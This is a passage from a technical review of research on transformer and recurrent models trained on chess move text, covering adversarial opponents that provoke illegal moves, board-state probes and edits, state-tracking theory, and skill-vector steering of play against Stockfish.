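| Detours | 51.6% | about 7% | 16.5% | 27.0% | 37.4% |
| Random play | 67.3% | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| Model's own moves | 17.2% | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |

The 97.2% for the random-game model includes two kinds of error. In 44.5% of games, the model played an illegal move. In 50.2%, it predicted the end of the game although legal moves remained. Both violate soundness, but the second is weaker evidence that the model tracks the pieces incorrectly, because it may simply be poor at recognising checkmate, stalemate and draws.

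Even the 44.5% is roughly twelve times what the model's average error rate would suggest. Games against the oracle lasted 51.5 moves on average after the opening, and the model made about 26 of them. Its legal-move rate on test games is 99.86%, and at that rate about 3.6% of games this long would contain an illegal move.

Against the random-game model, this search took about 29 seconds per game on one H100 graphics processor, 19 times as long as detours. It looks only one reply ahead, so its success rate is a lower bound on what an opponent could achieve. A variant that adds up the probabilities of many illegal replies, instead of using only the largest, forced an error in 48.1% of games against the Lichess model.

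Early endings also complicate the results for human games. About 70% of the Lichess games end by resignation, agreement or running out of time, so the end marker often follows a position where legal moves remain. When White played the model's own preferred moves, the Lichess model ended the game too early in 21.2% of cases and played an illegal move in only 3.0%. Balogh and Jelasity attribute this to overfitting to errors in the data. But a model that ends the game where a person would probably resign has predicted the text correctly, even though the test counts this as an error.

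When the Lichess model played both sides, it failed in 42.7% of games, slightly more often than against the oracle. Both sides can make errors in that test, and many of the failures are probably early endings. Against the illegal-move oracle, though, the large majority of errors for most models were illegal moves, and Balogh and Jelasity do not name the Lichess model among the exceptions.

### Why the Lichess model seems safer

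Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the Lichess model resists attack because it keeps steering the game towards familiar positions. It has learned which moves are good as well as which are legal, so it concentrates its probability on a few moves. They tested this idea with random openings, and the oracle's success rate more than doubled after 60 random moves. They conclude that the model hasn't learned the true rules in an abstract form.

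Playing strength probably contributes too. Against random play, the Lichess model's games lasted about 50 moves after the opening, compared with 107 for the random-game model. A competent player can checkmate a random one quickly, and the model can't make an illegal move after it has won. Random openings may remove this protection by putting the model in positions that it plays badly or that are already lost.

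Game length may also contribute to the increase. A game that starts with 60 random moves instead of the usual ten has 50 fewer moves left before it reaches the 150-move limit of the training data, beyond which the models become unreliable. Length can't explain the whole increase, because the oracle already succeeded in two-thirds of games after 20 random moves.

The Lichess model did better on games unlike its training data than the random-game model did on games like its own, at least by total failures (86.4% against 97.2%). If the high failure rate were simply due to training on human games, the Lichess model should have done worse. Both models could instead have learned a fairly accurate but imperfect procedure, which fails in different positions depending on the training games.

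Choosing the top token does not explain the illegal moves either. When the model samples from its four most probable tokens, the oracle succeeds against the Lichess model in 65.4% of games, and White playing the model's own preferences succeeds in 62.3%. With sampling, an unlikely illegal token has many chances to appear, so even non-adversarial play often leads to an error.

### Which rules break

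Balogh and Jelasity sorted the errors into seven types. Moving from an empty square, or moving one of the opponent's pieces, is the only type that clearly indicates a wrong board state. The most common errors include trying to move a piece that has no legal move and making other impossible moves, such as jumping over a piece or castling illegally. The illegal-move oracle caused more rule-related errors than the other opponents did.

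Toshniwal and colleagues' models still made similar errors after more training, such as moving pieces through blocked paths and missing checks. A model can overlook a pin, for example, even when it tracks the position of every piece correctly.

Which piece a model moves illegally depends on its training. Models trained on random games, and those trained to spread probability over all legal moves, mostly made illegal moves with the king. Models trained by next-token prediction on the large Stockfish and Lichess collections mostly made them with pawns.

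### Beyond 150 moves

Many models, especially those trained on all legal moves at once, fail almost immediately after a game exceeds 150 moves. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the models don't use an abstract board representation that is independent of sequence length.

But GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each place in the text and adds it to the token's vector. No training game reached the later places, so the network never learned suitable vectors for them. It could therefore play illegal moves there even if it had represented the board perfectly up to that point.

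Balogh and Jelasity provide some evidence for this explanation. They trained another 24 models with the LLaMA design, which encodes the distances between tokens instead of their absolute positions in the sequence. Some of these models could play legal moves beyond move 150, particularly those trained on all legal moves. They still showed a bias towards the 150-move limit, and they were less sound overall. The oracle forced an error in 65.9% of games against the LLaMA model trained on Lichess with next-token prediction, and most of the LLaMA models' errors came before move 150.

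The limit also makes some failure rates hard to compare. Against random play, the Lichess model that learned all legal moves failed in 91.4% of games, compared with 10.7% for the ordinary one. But the first model's games lasted 132 moves on average, because it did not favor winning moves, and only 15.1% of them contained an illegal move and 1.6% a wrong ending. The remaining failures are probably strings that aren't moves at all, such as e8q, which the model produces past the limit. Balogh and Jelasity therefore also consider how long the models last before failing, and by that measure training on all legal moves helped.

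### Whether the model uses the decoded board

Balogh and Jelasity also conclude in their abstract that the board states their probes extract have "no causal role in next token prediction in most of the models". This seems to contradict the successful edits. They support the conclusion with gradient measurements, the weak results of the board-state oracle, the lack of improvement from joint training, and a comparison between illegal moves and the decoded board.

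The gradients of the two tasks are nearly perpendicular at the last layer in all 24 models, with average cosine distances from 0.966 to 1.000. In 768 dimensions, however, random directions are nearly perpendicular too. Their cosine similarity averages zero and typically differs from it by only:

1/√768 ≈ 0.036

The Lichess model's average similarity of 0.034 is small, but over 10,000 games it is too consistent to be chance. There is no reference value for a model that does use the board, so it's unclear how large the similarity should be.

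The probe's gradient also depends mostly on the squares that it gets wrong or is unsure about. For a linear probe, it is:

g = sum over squares and classes of (p − y) × w

Here p is the probability the probe gives a class, y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and w is the probe's vector for that class. When the probe is confident and right about a board square, p − y is almost zero, so that square contributes almost nothing to the gradient. If the probe is unsure only about a rook on a8 and the next move is a knight move on the other side of the board, we should not expect the gradients to align, even if the model used the board to choose the move. A jointly trained probe makes almost no errors, so its gradient is even less informative.

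Similarity can also be a poor predictor of whether an edit works. *MetaOthello* edited boards in models trained on a mixture of two sets of Othello rules. Probe directions for one set were only moderately similar to those for the other, but they worked almost as well for editing boards under the other set. The similarities in the chess models were near zero, however, so this result weakens the gradient argument without refuting it.

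### What the board-state attack shows

The board-state oracle made the probe less accurate, but it made the random-game model play an illegal move less often than random play did (54.1% against 67.3%). If the model chose its moves from the board the probe decodes, reducing the probe's accuracy should have caused more illegal moves.

The board-state oracle caused more illegal moves than random play. This is hard to see in the totals because they combine illegal moves with wrong endings and other failures, and because games against random play last more than twice as long. In the model trained on 10 million random games, the oracle produced an illegal move in 13.4% of games, which averaged 44 moves, and random play did so in 9.3% of games, which averaged 107 moves. Dividing each share by the average game length gives about 3.0 illegal moves per 1,000 moves for the oracle and 0.9 for random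 play, counting both sides' moves.

| Training games | Board-state oracle | Detours | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 15.2 | 11.0 | 7.7 |
| 2 million random | 10.9 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| 10 million random | 3.1 | 2.6 | 0.9 |

By this measure, the board-state oracle is two to three and a half times as effective as random play, and somewhat more effective than detours, a method that doesn't use the probe. Much of the effect may therefore come from unusual positions, which are hard for both the probe and the model. The rates also don't account for differences between the stages of a game. So the attack doesn't prove that the model uses the decoded board, nor is it good evidence that the model doesn't.

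### Joint training with a probe

For the model trained on 10 million random games, a last-layer probe trained together with the model classified almost every square correctly, compared with 95.5% for a probe added afterwards. Joint training changed the model's legal-move rate by at most 0.01 points, and the illegal-move oracle still forced an error in 97.6% of games.

The most persuasive part of the argument is that the model kept making illegal moves even though the network had enough capacity to work out the whole board, and the correct board was in the same activations as the prediction. However, training a probe on the last layer rewards the network for representing the board there, where it is too late to use it to choose a move.

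Joint training also seems to have helped the Lichess model in unfamiliar positions. After 60 random moves, random play caused a failure in 34.3% of games with a joint probe and 49.5% without one. With 1,000 games per model, this difference is about seven standard errors. The illegal-move oracle's success rate fell from 86.4% to 79.7%, and the other three opponents also did worse. After 20 random moves, the differences were small and went in both directions.

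Balogh and Jelasity call the effect of joint training negligible, which is accurate for familiar openings. The results after 60 random moves suggest better board tracking may matter more when familiar patterns no longer help. But each figure comes from a single trained model, and retraining from a different random start could give a different result.

### Illegal moves on the decoded board

Balogh and Jelasity also checked whether the illegal moves that the board-state oracle provoked would have been legal on the board that the probe decoded from the activations. This was true of 19.3% of these moves in the Lichess model and 14.4% in the model trained on 10 million random games. The rest were illegal on both the decoded board and the true one. These figures follow the table caption's definition of the share, because the text defines it the opposite way and only the caption's version fits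 the paper's conclusion.

They infer that the oracle's successes don't come from misleading the probe. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the model ignores the board. If a model places every piece correctly but fails to account for a pin, its move will be illegal on the decoded board too. The models' types of error suggest this happens often.

The shares also need a baseline for coincidental matches, which could be estimated by checking each illegal move against the decoded board from another game at the same stage. Most pairs of squares are illegal moves on almost any board, so an illegal move would rarely be legal on a slightly wrong board by coincidence. A share of 14 or 19% could therefore indicate that the model and the probe often make the same mistakes. The share must also shrink as the probe becomes more accurate, because an illegal move can look legal on a perfectly decoded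 board only if the board omits information such as castling rights. Its decline with larger training sets is therefore not evidence of a weaker causal link.

Another comparison measures the overlap between three sets of moves: those legal on the true board, those legal on the board decoded by the probe, and those the model gives at least 1% probability. The last two sets always differ noticeably. In models trained on human games, this is partly because people avoid many legal moves. The difference in models trained on random games is more relevant, since those games contain no such preference.

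### Reconciling the attacks with the edits

The two kinds of experiment most likely appear to contradict each other because they examine different layers. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read the last layer, while Karvonen's edits worked best in the middle of the network and had almost no effect at the end. If the board at the last layer is left over from use in earlier layers, both results are correct, and the claim that the decoded board has no causal role applies only to the last layer.

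Other work also makes this explanation plausible. In the UCI model that Davis and Sukthankar examined, too, much of the choice of move happens before the last layer. In its discussion of Othello-GPT, *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) suggests that a single layer is enough for reading a model's record of the world, but that controlling the model may require edits at several layers, because different layers build and use that record.

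Karvonen's models also differ from Balogh and Jelasity's in notation, width and probe labels, but these differences are a less convincing explanation. The 12-layer model in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* matches Balogh and Jelasity's on all three, and edits to it still worked in most cases. The main remaining difference is that the 12-layer model was trained on about six times as many Lichess games.

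The two kinds of experiment also use different positions. The edits to the 12-layer model mostly cover openings from normal human games, while the illegal-move oracle is designed to lead the game away from such positions. A model could use its internal board in the opening and rely on cruder rules in strange positions, or it could use the board throughout but apply the rules of chess badly. Neither group tested edits in the positions where the oracle succeeds.

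### An experiment that could decide

Balogh and Jelasity (2026) published their trained models and probes in *chess-models*, so other researchers could run the missing edits on the models in dispute. They would need to train a new probe on the activations after each of the 12 layers, then delete the piece the model is about to move, one layer at a time. As a control, they could subtract a different piece's vector at the same strength.

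If the choice of layer explains the contradiction, edits in the middle layers should make the predicted moves fit the altered board, while edits in the last layer should have little effect. If edits with well-chosen strengths fail at every layer, but the same method works on Karvonen's models, the claim that these models don't use the decoded board would be much stronger. The board-state oracle could then attack the probe at the layer where edits work best, which would be a fairer test than attacking it at the last layer.

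Researchers could also investigate why the models fail by correcting their internal boards. For each game in which the illegal-move oracle succeeded, they would use a probe to read the board from the middle layers just before the error. If the probe places a relevant piece on the wrong square, they could edit the activations to correct its position and check whether the illegal move is still the model's top choice. If it isn't, the model made the error because it had lost track of the board. If the board was already correct, the fault is more likely to be in how the later layers apply the rules, and better piece tracking alone would not make the model sound.

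## Training networks to output the full board from moves

Illegal moves and probe errors can each have several causes. *Chess-World-Model*, by Benjamin Walker and Terry Lyons, avoids this ambiguity by training networks to output the position after every move. This training doesn't reward good moves, and the output layer replaces the probe, so a wrong square means the network failed to work out the position. One possible reason is a mathematical limit on transformers.

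### Chess as a problem of tracking swaps

Solving a state-tracking problem means finding the final state from a starting state and a list of updates. Some of these problems are easy to solve all at once. For example, counting the flips of a light switch is enough to tell whether the light ends up on. Following five balls while someone swaps them in pairs is harder, because the order of the swaps matters.

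Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that tracking chess in UCI notation is at least as hard as following the five balls. Their position has a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8 to e8. These 12 single moves exchange the pieces on a8 and c8:

a8a7 a1b1 c8c6 b1a1 a7c7 a1b1 c6a6 b1a1 c7c8 a1b1 a6a8 b1a1

In Merrill and colleagues' proof, two black pieces, one of them a rook, repeatedly swap squares while a white piece moves back and forth between a1 and b1. Both black pieces move only along ranks and files, so the text is the same whichever one is the rook. After many swaps, a reader can find the rook only by following all of them. PGN would name the piece, as in "Ra7", and Merrill and colleagues note that standard notation may make the problem easier. *M²RNN* (2026) repeats the result without limiting it to notation that leaves out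 the piece's name, but the proof doesn't cover Karvonen's models, which read PGN.

Each layer of a transformer processes all tokens in parallel, so the number of successive steps depends on the number of layers and doesn't grow with the length of the game. Transformers with a fixed number of layers can only solve problems in TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. The five-ball problem is among the hardest in NC¹, a class whose circuits can grow deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. Most researchers believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can track chess in UCI notation for games of every length.

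The proof applies to an idealised game without draws. Under the official rules, a game ends once each side has made 75 moves in a row without a capture or pawn move, so no real game can be arbitrarily long.

The number of layers a transformer needs also grows slowly. It can combine neighbouring updates into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on, so each round doubles the length covered. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a transformer with d layers can solve any state-tracking problem with finitely many states for inputs of length up to:

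2^((d − 9)/4) + 1

The formula gives about 54 symbols for 32 layers and nearly 14,000 for 64. The paper's introduction gives 107 for 32 layers, apparently because it leaves out a rounding step. For the 6 to 16 layers of most chess models, the formula guarantees almost nothing, but transformers that Merrill and Sabharwal trained on sequences of random rearrangements of five objects did better. According to their fitted curve, a network with 6 layers and a width of 512 stays at least 95% accurate for about 23 rearrangements, and one with 12 layers for about 55.

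Writing 23 such rearrangements as chess moves in the way shown above would take more than 700 single moves. A chess network would also need some layers to recognise the swaps, so the numbers don't apply directly to chess networks. Still, the theoretical limit seems to matter little in games of 70 or 80 single moves.

Even with enough layers, a network may not learn a solution that works on inputs longer than those it was trained on. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) describes two tasks with very similar structure that differ sharply in how well solutions generalize to longer inputs, and existing theory doesn't explain why.

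### Networks that update a stored state

Recurrent networks such as the LSTM update a stored state with each move. In the modern linear designs, the update has the form:

new state = A × old state + B × x

Here x is the vector for the current move, and the matrices A and B can depend on it. Because the update is linear, a computer can process a whole game in parallel during training, which is hard with an LSTM.

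How much such a network can track depends on A. A diagonal matrix only rescales each stored number separately, and Merrill and colleagues proved that designs of this kind, including Mamba, have the same theoretical limit as transformers. A fuller matrix can exchange two numbers. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, illustrate this with Gated DeltaNet, whose update includes a matrix built from a vector k. If k = (1, −1)/√2, then:

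I − kkᵀ = ½ × [1 1; 1 1]

I − 2kkᵀ = [0 1; 1 0]

The first matrix replaces two numbers with their average, so their order is lost. The second swaps them. The original Gated DeltaNet can get no closer to a swap than the first matrix, but a version that doubles one coefficient can approach the second. Researchers call this version Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues because a swap reverses the sign of the difference between the two numbers.

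In *Olmo Hybrid*'s tests, this recurrent design followed long series of swaps almost perfectly, while a transformer's accuracy fell quickly. The transformer was better at looking up an item in a long list, because a recurrent network has a fixed-size memory. This limit should matter less in chess, where fewer than 240 bits can record what is on all 64 squares.

Walker and Lyons compared a transformer with this version of Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-3 and SLiCE. In SLiCE, which they helped develop, the matrix is made of 8 × 8 blocks, so numbers within a block can mix. In *Structured Linear CDEs* (2025), which introduced SLiCE, SLiCE networks learned to track rearrangements of five objects, while Mamba and a diagonal design did not.

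### Ten million games and 75 labels

The dataset is 10 million Lichess games from March 2025, with about 0.5% held back for validation. Each move is a single token, and after every move the network outputs 75 labels. 64 of them give the board state, and the other 11 give the rest of the state, including the two move counters. A prediction counts as correct only if all 75 labels are right.

The main test uses 10,000 human games from the following month. A second test uses random legal games cut to the same lengths. The networks never trained on random games, but every move in them also occurs in the training data, so any drop in accuracy comes from unfamiliar sequences and positions.

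The table shows the percentage of positions that each network got entirely right. The first number in each cell is for human games and the second for random games of the same length.

| Design | About 3M parameters, 1 layer | About 8M, 2 layers | 17–21M, 4 layers | 35–43M, 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 26.7 / 12.4 | 74.4 / 39.1 | 99.86 / 92.5 | 99.96 / 97.4 |
| SLiCE | 41.2 / 19.4 | 96.6 / 74.7 | 99.85 / 94.4 | 99.95 / 96.6 |
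| Mamba-3 | 52.0 / 26.5 | 98.1 / 81.6 | 99.94 / 97.5 | 99.99 / 99.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 49.5 / 23.7 | 99.1 / 88.4 | 99.93 / 98.1 | 99.96 / 98.7 |

The recurrent networks lead clearly at the two smallest sizes. At the largest size, all four designs are almost perfect on human games, and the transformer is slightly better than SLiCE on random ones. About 17% of the move sequences in the human-game test also occur in the training games. When these are excluded, the largest networks still get 99.93% to 99.98% of positions right, so memorised openings can't explain their scores on human games.

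The parameter counts overstate the effective size of the smallest networks. Each network has a table with a vector for every combination of start square, end square and promotion, but only 1,968 of the 20,480 combinations occur in the games. In the smallest transformer, this table holds about 2.6 million of the 3.1 million parameters.

As in the tests with random openings, random games exposed errors that did not show up in human games. The difference is larger for whole games than for single positions. The largest networks got every position right in at least 99% of the human games, but in only 74% to 89% of the random games of the same length.

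### Long games and the move counters

Random games played to their natural end last 328 single moves on average, compared with 69 for the human games. The table shows the largest networks' results on these full-length games, again as percentages of positions.

| Design | All 75 labels right | All 64 squares right | Both counters right | All 75 labels right, moves 240–260 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 72.9 | 81.3 | 84.9 | 72.8 |
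| SLiCE | 73.5 | 85.0 | 84.8 | 82.0 |
| Mamba-3 | 81.1 | 92.1 | 87.0 | 88.3 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 61.2 | 87.4 | 65.9 | 13.2 |

Gated DeltaNet drops to 61% largely because it gets the move counters wrong. Between moves 240 and 260, it rarely gets a whole position right, yet 98.6% of its labels are correct, or about one error in 75. A wrong move number and little else would produce this result. The move number doesn't affect which moves are legal. When only the squares are scored, Gated DeltaNet comes second and the transformer last.

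After about 500 single moves, no network gets a whole position right. By then the move number is above 250, which human games almost never reach. The output layer treats each value of a counter such as the move number as a separate class, so a network can't learn to output values that are missing from its training data. These failures are therefore weak evidence that the networks have lost track of the pieces. The share of positions with all 64 squares right is a better measure of that, though even by this measure the transformer makes an error in nearly one position in five.

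### What the recurrent networks gain from richer updates

Walker and Lyons also trained a simpler version of each recurrent design. On random games of matched length, SLiCE beat its diagonal version by 5 to 22 percentage points, and Mamba-3 beat Mamba-2 by 3 to 13. The two versions also differ in size, but SLiCE with 18.6 million parameters still beat the diagonal version with 27.2 million, 94.4% to 91.3%.

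Gated DeltaNet gives the cleanest comparison because its two versions have the same number of parameters. Allowing negative eigenvalues added 8 points at the second size and 2 at the third, but subtracted 0.15 at the largest. Being able to swap stored numbers seems to help most in networks with few layers.

That ability can't explain the whole lead over the transformer. Mamba-2 has diagonal updates, which give it the same theoretical limit as a transformer. Yet at about 8 million parameters, it scored 68.4% on matched random games, compared with the transformer's 39.1%. Depth is a more likely explanation. A two-layer transformer can carry out only a few steps in a row, while a recurrent layer performs one update for every move. With six layers, the transformer (97.4%) overtakes Mamba-2 (95.8%).

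Merrill and colleagues found a similar need for depth in their experiments. Their transformers needed more layers for longer inputs, even on a problem that fixed-depth circuits can solve, while a one-layer recurrent network was enough at every length they tried. In the chess networks, however, width and depth increase together, so it is unclear from the results which of them the small transformers lack.

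Each result in the comparison comes from a single trained network, so the published confidence intervals account for variation from the choice of test games but not from the random start of training. Retraining could easily reverse the differences at the largest size, which are a few hundredths of a point on human games. Retraining is unlikely to close the 49-point gap between Gated DeltaNet and the transformer at the second size. Better tuning might narrow that gap, because the transformer's best learning rate at the three smaller sizes was the highest that Walker and Lyons tried.

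### Why an older recurrent network did worse

The small recurrent networks' lead seems to conflict with the results of Toshniwal and colleagues, whose LSTM was worse than their transformer at predicting legal moves. The theoretical limit discussed above doesn't apply to the LSTM, because its non-linear updates can express any state-tracking problem with finitely many states. It more likely had trouble learning from the data.

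One difference is the training objective. In next-move training, if a network loses track of a knight on c6, the mistake may not increase the loss until many moves later, when the knight moves or blocks another piece. An LSTM then has to learn from an error that occurred far back in the sequence. In *Chess-World-Model*, the same mistake increases the loss after every move until the network corrects it.

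The two studies also differ in their data and networks. Walker and Lyons trained on 10 million games, at least 50 times as many as Toshniwal and colleagues. Their transformers and recurrent networks were similar in size and had at most six layers, whereas Toshniwal and colleagues used a 12-layer transformer that was much larger than their LSTM. Recurrent networks may therefore need more games or more direct training, and transformers may need more layers. Training Mamba-3 or Gated DeltaNet to predict next moves on the same 10 million games would show how much of the difference comes from the training objective.

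### What the supervised results say about next-move models

The largest transformer in *Chess-World-Model* is less than half the size of the models that Balogh and Jelasity attacked, and has half as many layers. It was trained only on human games, yet it gets at least 99.2% of squares right on full-length random games. In a next-move model trained on 10 million random games, a last-layer probe got 95.5%, although those games were much shorter. The lower score therefore probably comes from next-move training or from the probe, rather than from a limit of the transformer design.

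The networks that output the board learned from 75 correct labels after every move, while a move-text model gets no board labels. Their accuracy shows that a small transformer can learn to compute the board from moves, but it doesn't show how much of that computation a network learns when trained only to predict the next move.

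## Estimating player rating and steering play with a skill vector

Weak and strong players often choose different moves in the same position, so information about the players can help a network predict moves. Karvonen looked for this information in the two models used in the earlier board-state probing, then edited it to try to change how well the models play.

### Why playing strength helps to predict moves

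Suppose that in some position, strong players make a certain capture 90% of the time and weak players 50% of the time, and that half of all players are strong. Without any information about the player, the best prediction is a 70% chance of the capture. The average loss when predicting whether the player captures is then 0.88 bits. A model that could tell the two groups apart would have a loss of 0.47 bits for strong players and 1 bit for weak ones, or 0.73 bits on average.

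The earlier moves are evidence about the players' strength. An ideal predictor would weight each possible strength s by its probability given the game so far:

p(next move | game) = sum over s of p(s | game) × p(next move | game, s)

If weak players make a certain blunder in 10% of cases and strong ones in 2%, one such blunder changes the odds that the player is weak from 1:1 to 5:1. The best estimate of the probability of the capture then drops from 70% to about 57%.

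A network could lower its loss without this calculation by using any internal feature that correlates with playing strength, such as a rough count of recent blunders. Karvonen compares this to a network that OpenAI trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. That network's activations turned out to indicate whether a review was favourable.

### Probes for White's rating

Karvonen first trained a linear probe to predict White's rating from the activations between turns 25 and 35, since a player's strength is hard to judge from earlier moves. The probe was wrong by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network.

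Most ratings in the dataset lie between 1550 and 1900, so even a probe with no information would be fairly close. If half lie in that range and the ratings follow a bell curve, always guessing the average would give an error of about 207 points. The untrained network therefore seems to barely improve on that guess. The trained network reduces the error by 30%, which corresponds to explaining about half the variance in ratings.

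To get a clearer result, Karvonen left out mid-rated players and trained the probe to tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. It classified 90.5% of players correctly on the 16-layer model and 88.6% on the 8-layer model. Probes on the untrained networks reached 69.3% and 70.2%, respectively.

The 70% is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the sizes of the two groups. If they were equal, guessing would score 50%, and the untrained networks would provide some information about the players. If the groups had their natural sizes, the same bell curve would put about 70% of these players in the weaker group, and a probe could match the untrained networks' score by always answering "weak". Karvonen's first post gives the thresholds as 1516 and 2029. These aren't round numbers, so they look like boundaries between groups of equal size, which would favour the first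 interpretation.

Garg's measure, which places a score between a floor and a ceiling, gives 69% for the larger model if the floor is the untrained network's score and the ceiling is 100%. But the real ceiling must be lower, because people sometimes play better or worse than their rating, so the probe may be closer to the best possible score than 69% suggests. Nobody has measured how well the ratings can be distinguished using 25 to 35 turns of a single game.

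Accuracy also depends on the layer. The rating probe is most accurate at the last layer, while the board is easiest to read in the middle or later layers. Karvonen suggests that the model computes the board and a range of possible moves in parallel with its estimate of the players' strength, and that this estimate affects the choice of move in the final layers. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that the probe reads the rating from the predicted moves. The last layer holds the model's prediction, and a prediction that gives much of its probability to poor moves indicates weak players, so the probe could work even if the model had no separate estimate of strength.

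In untrained networks, the rating probes also become more accurate in deeper layers, which Karvonen calls peculiar. This may be because every attention layer, even with random weights, mixes in information from more of the earlier text. Deeper activations might then contain a rough summary of the whole record, including, for example, the number of captures and checks marked in the notation. A probe could use these counts if they differ between weak and strong games.

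### What the rating probe may read

Karvonen acknowledges that the probe may pick up a feature that is only correlated with skill. The opening is an obvious candidate, because its moves are still in the text at turn 25 and strong players choose different openings from weak ones. Testing the probe on weak and strong players who chose the same opening would show how much it depends on the opening.

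Another possibility is that the probe detects how one-sided the game is. Weak players blunder pieces more often, so by turn 30 one side in their games may more often have a decisive advantage. The last layer does seem to contain this information. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) includes a two-dimensional map of a similar model's last-layer activations, on which decided positions lie apart from opening positions. A probe that relied on this information would classify ratings better than chance, but it would misjudge a strong player who had just won a piece from another strong player.

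The length of the game so far can't explain much of the probe's accuracy, because all the activations come from the same range of turns. But short games never reach that range, so the accuracy figure doesn't include games that ended early because of a blunder.

In Karvonen's published code, *chess_llm_interpretability*, the label is also only White's rating. Because Lichess usually pairs players of similar strength, the probe could predict White's rating well from the quality of Black's moves or of the game as a whole. Testing the probe on games between a strong and a weak player would distinguish these possibilities.

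The paper includes none of these controls. A useful baseline would be a simple classifier given only the opening, the number of pieces left on each side and the number of blunders that Stockfish finds. If this classifier also reached 90%, the probe's score would show only that the network records basic facts like these. A more direct test would replace one good move in a strong player's game with a blunder and measure how much the probe's estimate drops.

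### Two ways to compute a skill vector

A skill vector is a direction in activation space that separates games by strong players from games by weak ones. Karvonen computed it in two ways. One uses the weights of the rating probe, which, as Karvonen's second post, *Manipulating Chess-GPT’s World Model* (2024), explains, form a 512-by-2 matrix. One column, h, gives the score for "strong" and the other, l, gives the score for "weak". For an activation vector x, the probe's probability of "strong" is:

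p(strong) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x·(h − l)))

Only the difference h − l matters, so it serves as the skill vector. Adding a positive multiple of it to x raises the probe's probability of "strong" by construction, but experiments are needed to determine whether the model also plays better.

The other method doesn't use a probe. Karvonen averaged the activations between turns 25 and 35 over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 games by weak ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

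v = mean of x in strong games − mean of x in weak games

The contrastive activations method takes the difference v between the mean activations of two groups. This vector usually points in a different direction from the weights of a linear probe trained to separate the groups. If the activations in each group are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹v. A probe therefore gives little weight to features that vary a lot within each group. For example, if two uncorrelated features each differ by 1 on average between the groups and have variances of 1 and 9, the difference of means is (1, 1), but the probe's direction is (1, 1/9).

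Adding v once moves the average activation for weak games exactly to the average for strong games. It therefore shifts everything that differs on average between the two groups, including any difference in openings or in how one-sided the games are. The vector is named for how Karvonen chose the games, and it may contain more than skill.

Karvonen added a vector to the MLP bias in each chosen layer. The bias is a constant that the layer adds to its output, so this has the same effect as adding the vector to the residual stream at every character of the game, without extra computation. The vectors come from turns 25 to 35, but Karvonen observed that they work throughout the game.

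The table gives the best settings for each method and the resulting win rates against Stockfish, counting a draw as half a win. The rows for adding a vector use games that begin with 20 random moves, and the rows for subtracting it use ordinary games. The layer numbers appear to start at 0, so 15 is the last layer of the larger model.

| Model and edit | Difference of means: layers, scale | Win rate | Probe vector: layers, scale | Win rate |
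|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, added | 11–15, 0.1 | 43.2% | 13–15, 2.5 | 42.2% |
| 8 layers, added | 4–7, 0.1 | 31.3% | 5–7, 0.6 | 24.7% |
| 16 layers, subtracted | 1–15, 0.1 | 11.9% | 7–15, 1.1 | 7.9% |
| 8 layers, subtracted | 3–7, 0.2 | 5.5% | 5–7, 1.2 | 3.8% |

Karvonen reports that contrastive activations were more successful than probe vectors in all the skill tests. The table supports this when Karvonen adds the vector, but when Karvonen subtracts it, the probe vector lowers the win rate further.

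The scales for the two methods aren't comparable. Karvonen rescaled the probe vectors to length 1 but left the differences of means as they were. The code in *chess_llm_interpretability* also makes these differences longer than the formula would, because it sums the activations at all the selected positions in each game but divides only by the number of games. If it selects about ten positions per game, a scale of 0.1 adds roughly one true difference of means in each edited layer. So the edit is larger than it looks, especially since the additions build up across successive layers.

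### Games against Stockfish

Karvonen tested the differences of means in 5,000 games per setting against Stockfish 16 at level 0. Half of the settings used the normal starting position, and the other half began with 20 random moves. The numbers in brackets are the change in win rate, converted into Elo points with the formula for expected scores.

| Model and start | No edit | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
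|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, ordinary | 69.6% | 72.3% (+23) | 11.9% (−492) |
| 8 layers, ordinary | 49.6% | 54.8% (+36) | 5.5% (−491) |
| 16 layers, random | 16.7% | 43.2% (+232) | 5.9% (−202) |
| 8 layers, random | 15.7% | 31.3% (+155) | 3.6% (−279) |

Without an edit, both models score a little higher in ordinary games than in Karvonen's main strength test, where they won 64% and 46%. For the ordinary games, Karvonen limited Stockfish to 100,000 positions per move, instead of the tenth of a second used in the main test, so that processor speed would not affect the results.

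The paper's abstract reports that the vector improves the win rate "by up to 2.6 times". This figure comes from the larger model's games with random starts, where the vector raises the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. The random moves had cut the win rate from 69.6% to 16.7%, so the vector restores half of the loss. For the smaller model, it restores 46%. In ordinary games, the same method adds only 23 to 36 Elo points.

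The drop in the model's win rate after random starts must come from something about the language models. If many of the starting positions were lost for one side, results would depend more on chance, but that would pull the win rate towards 50%, not down to 17%. Stockfish's results also don't drop after random starts, since its level 2 scores 81.2% against its level 0 both in ordinary games and after 20 random moves.

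*Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* offers an explanation based on the training objective. Players who begin with 20 random moves are unlikely to be strong, so a good predictor of human games should predict more weak moves. Karvonen ran the larger model's rating probe on 4,000 games with random starts, and it classified 99.4% of the players as weak.

This supports the explanation, but the probe has to classify every game as weak or strong, even one that resembles neither group. Strong players' games may be more orderly than weak players' games, in which case a probe would classify any chaotic game as weak. The 99.4% would be more convincing if a probe trained on the full range of ratings gave these games a low but plausible rating.

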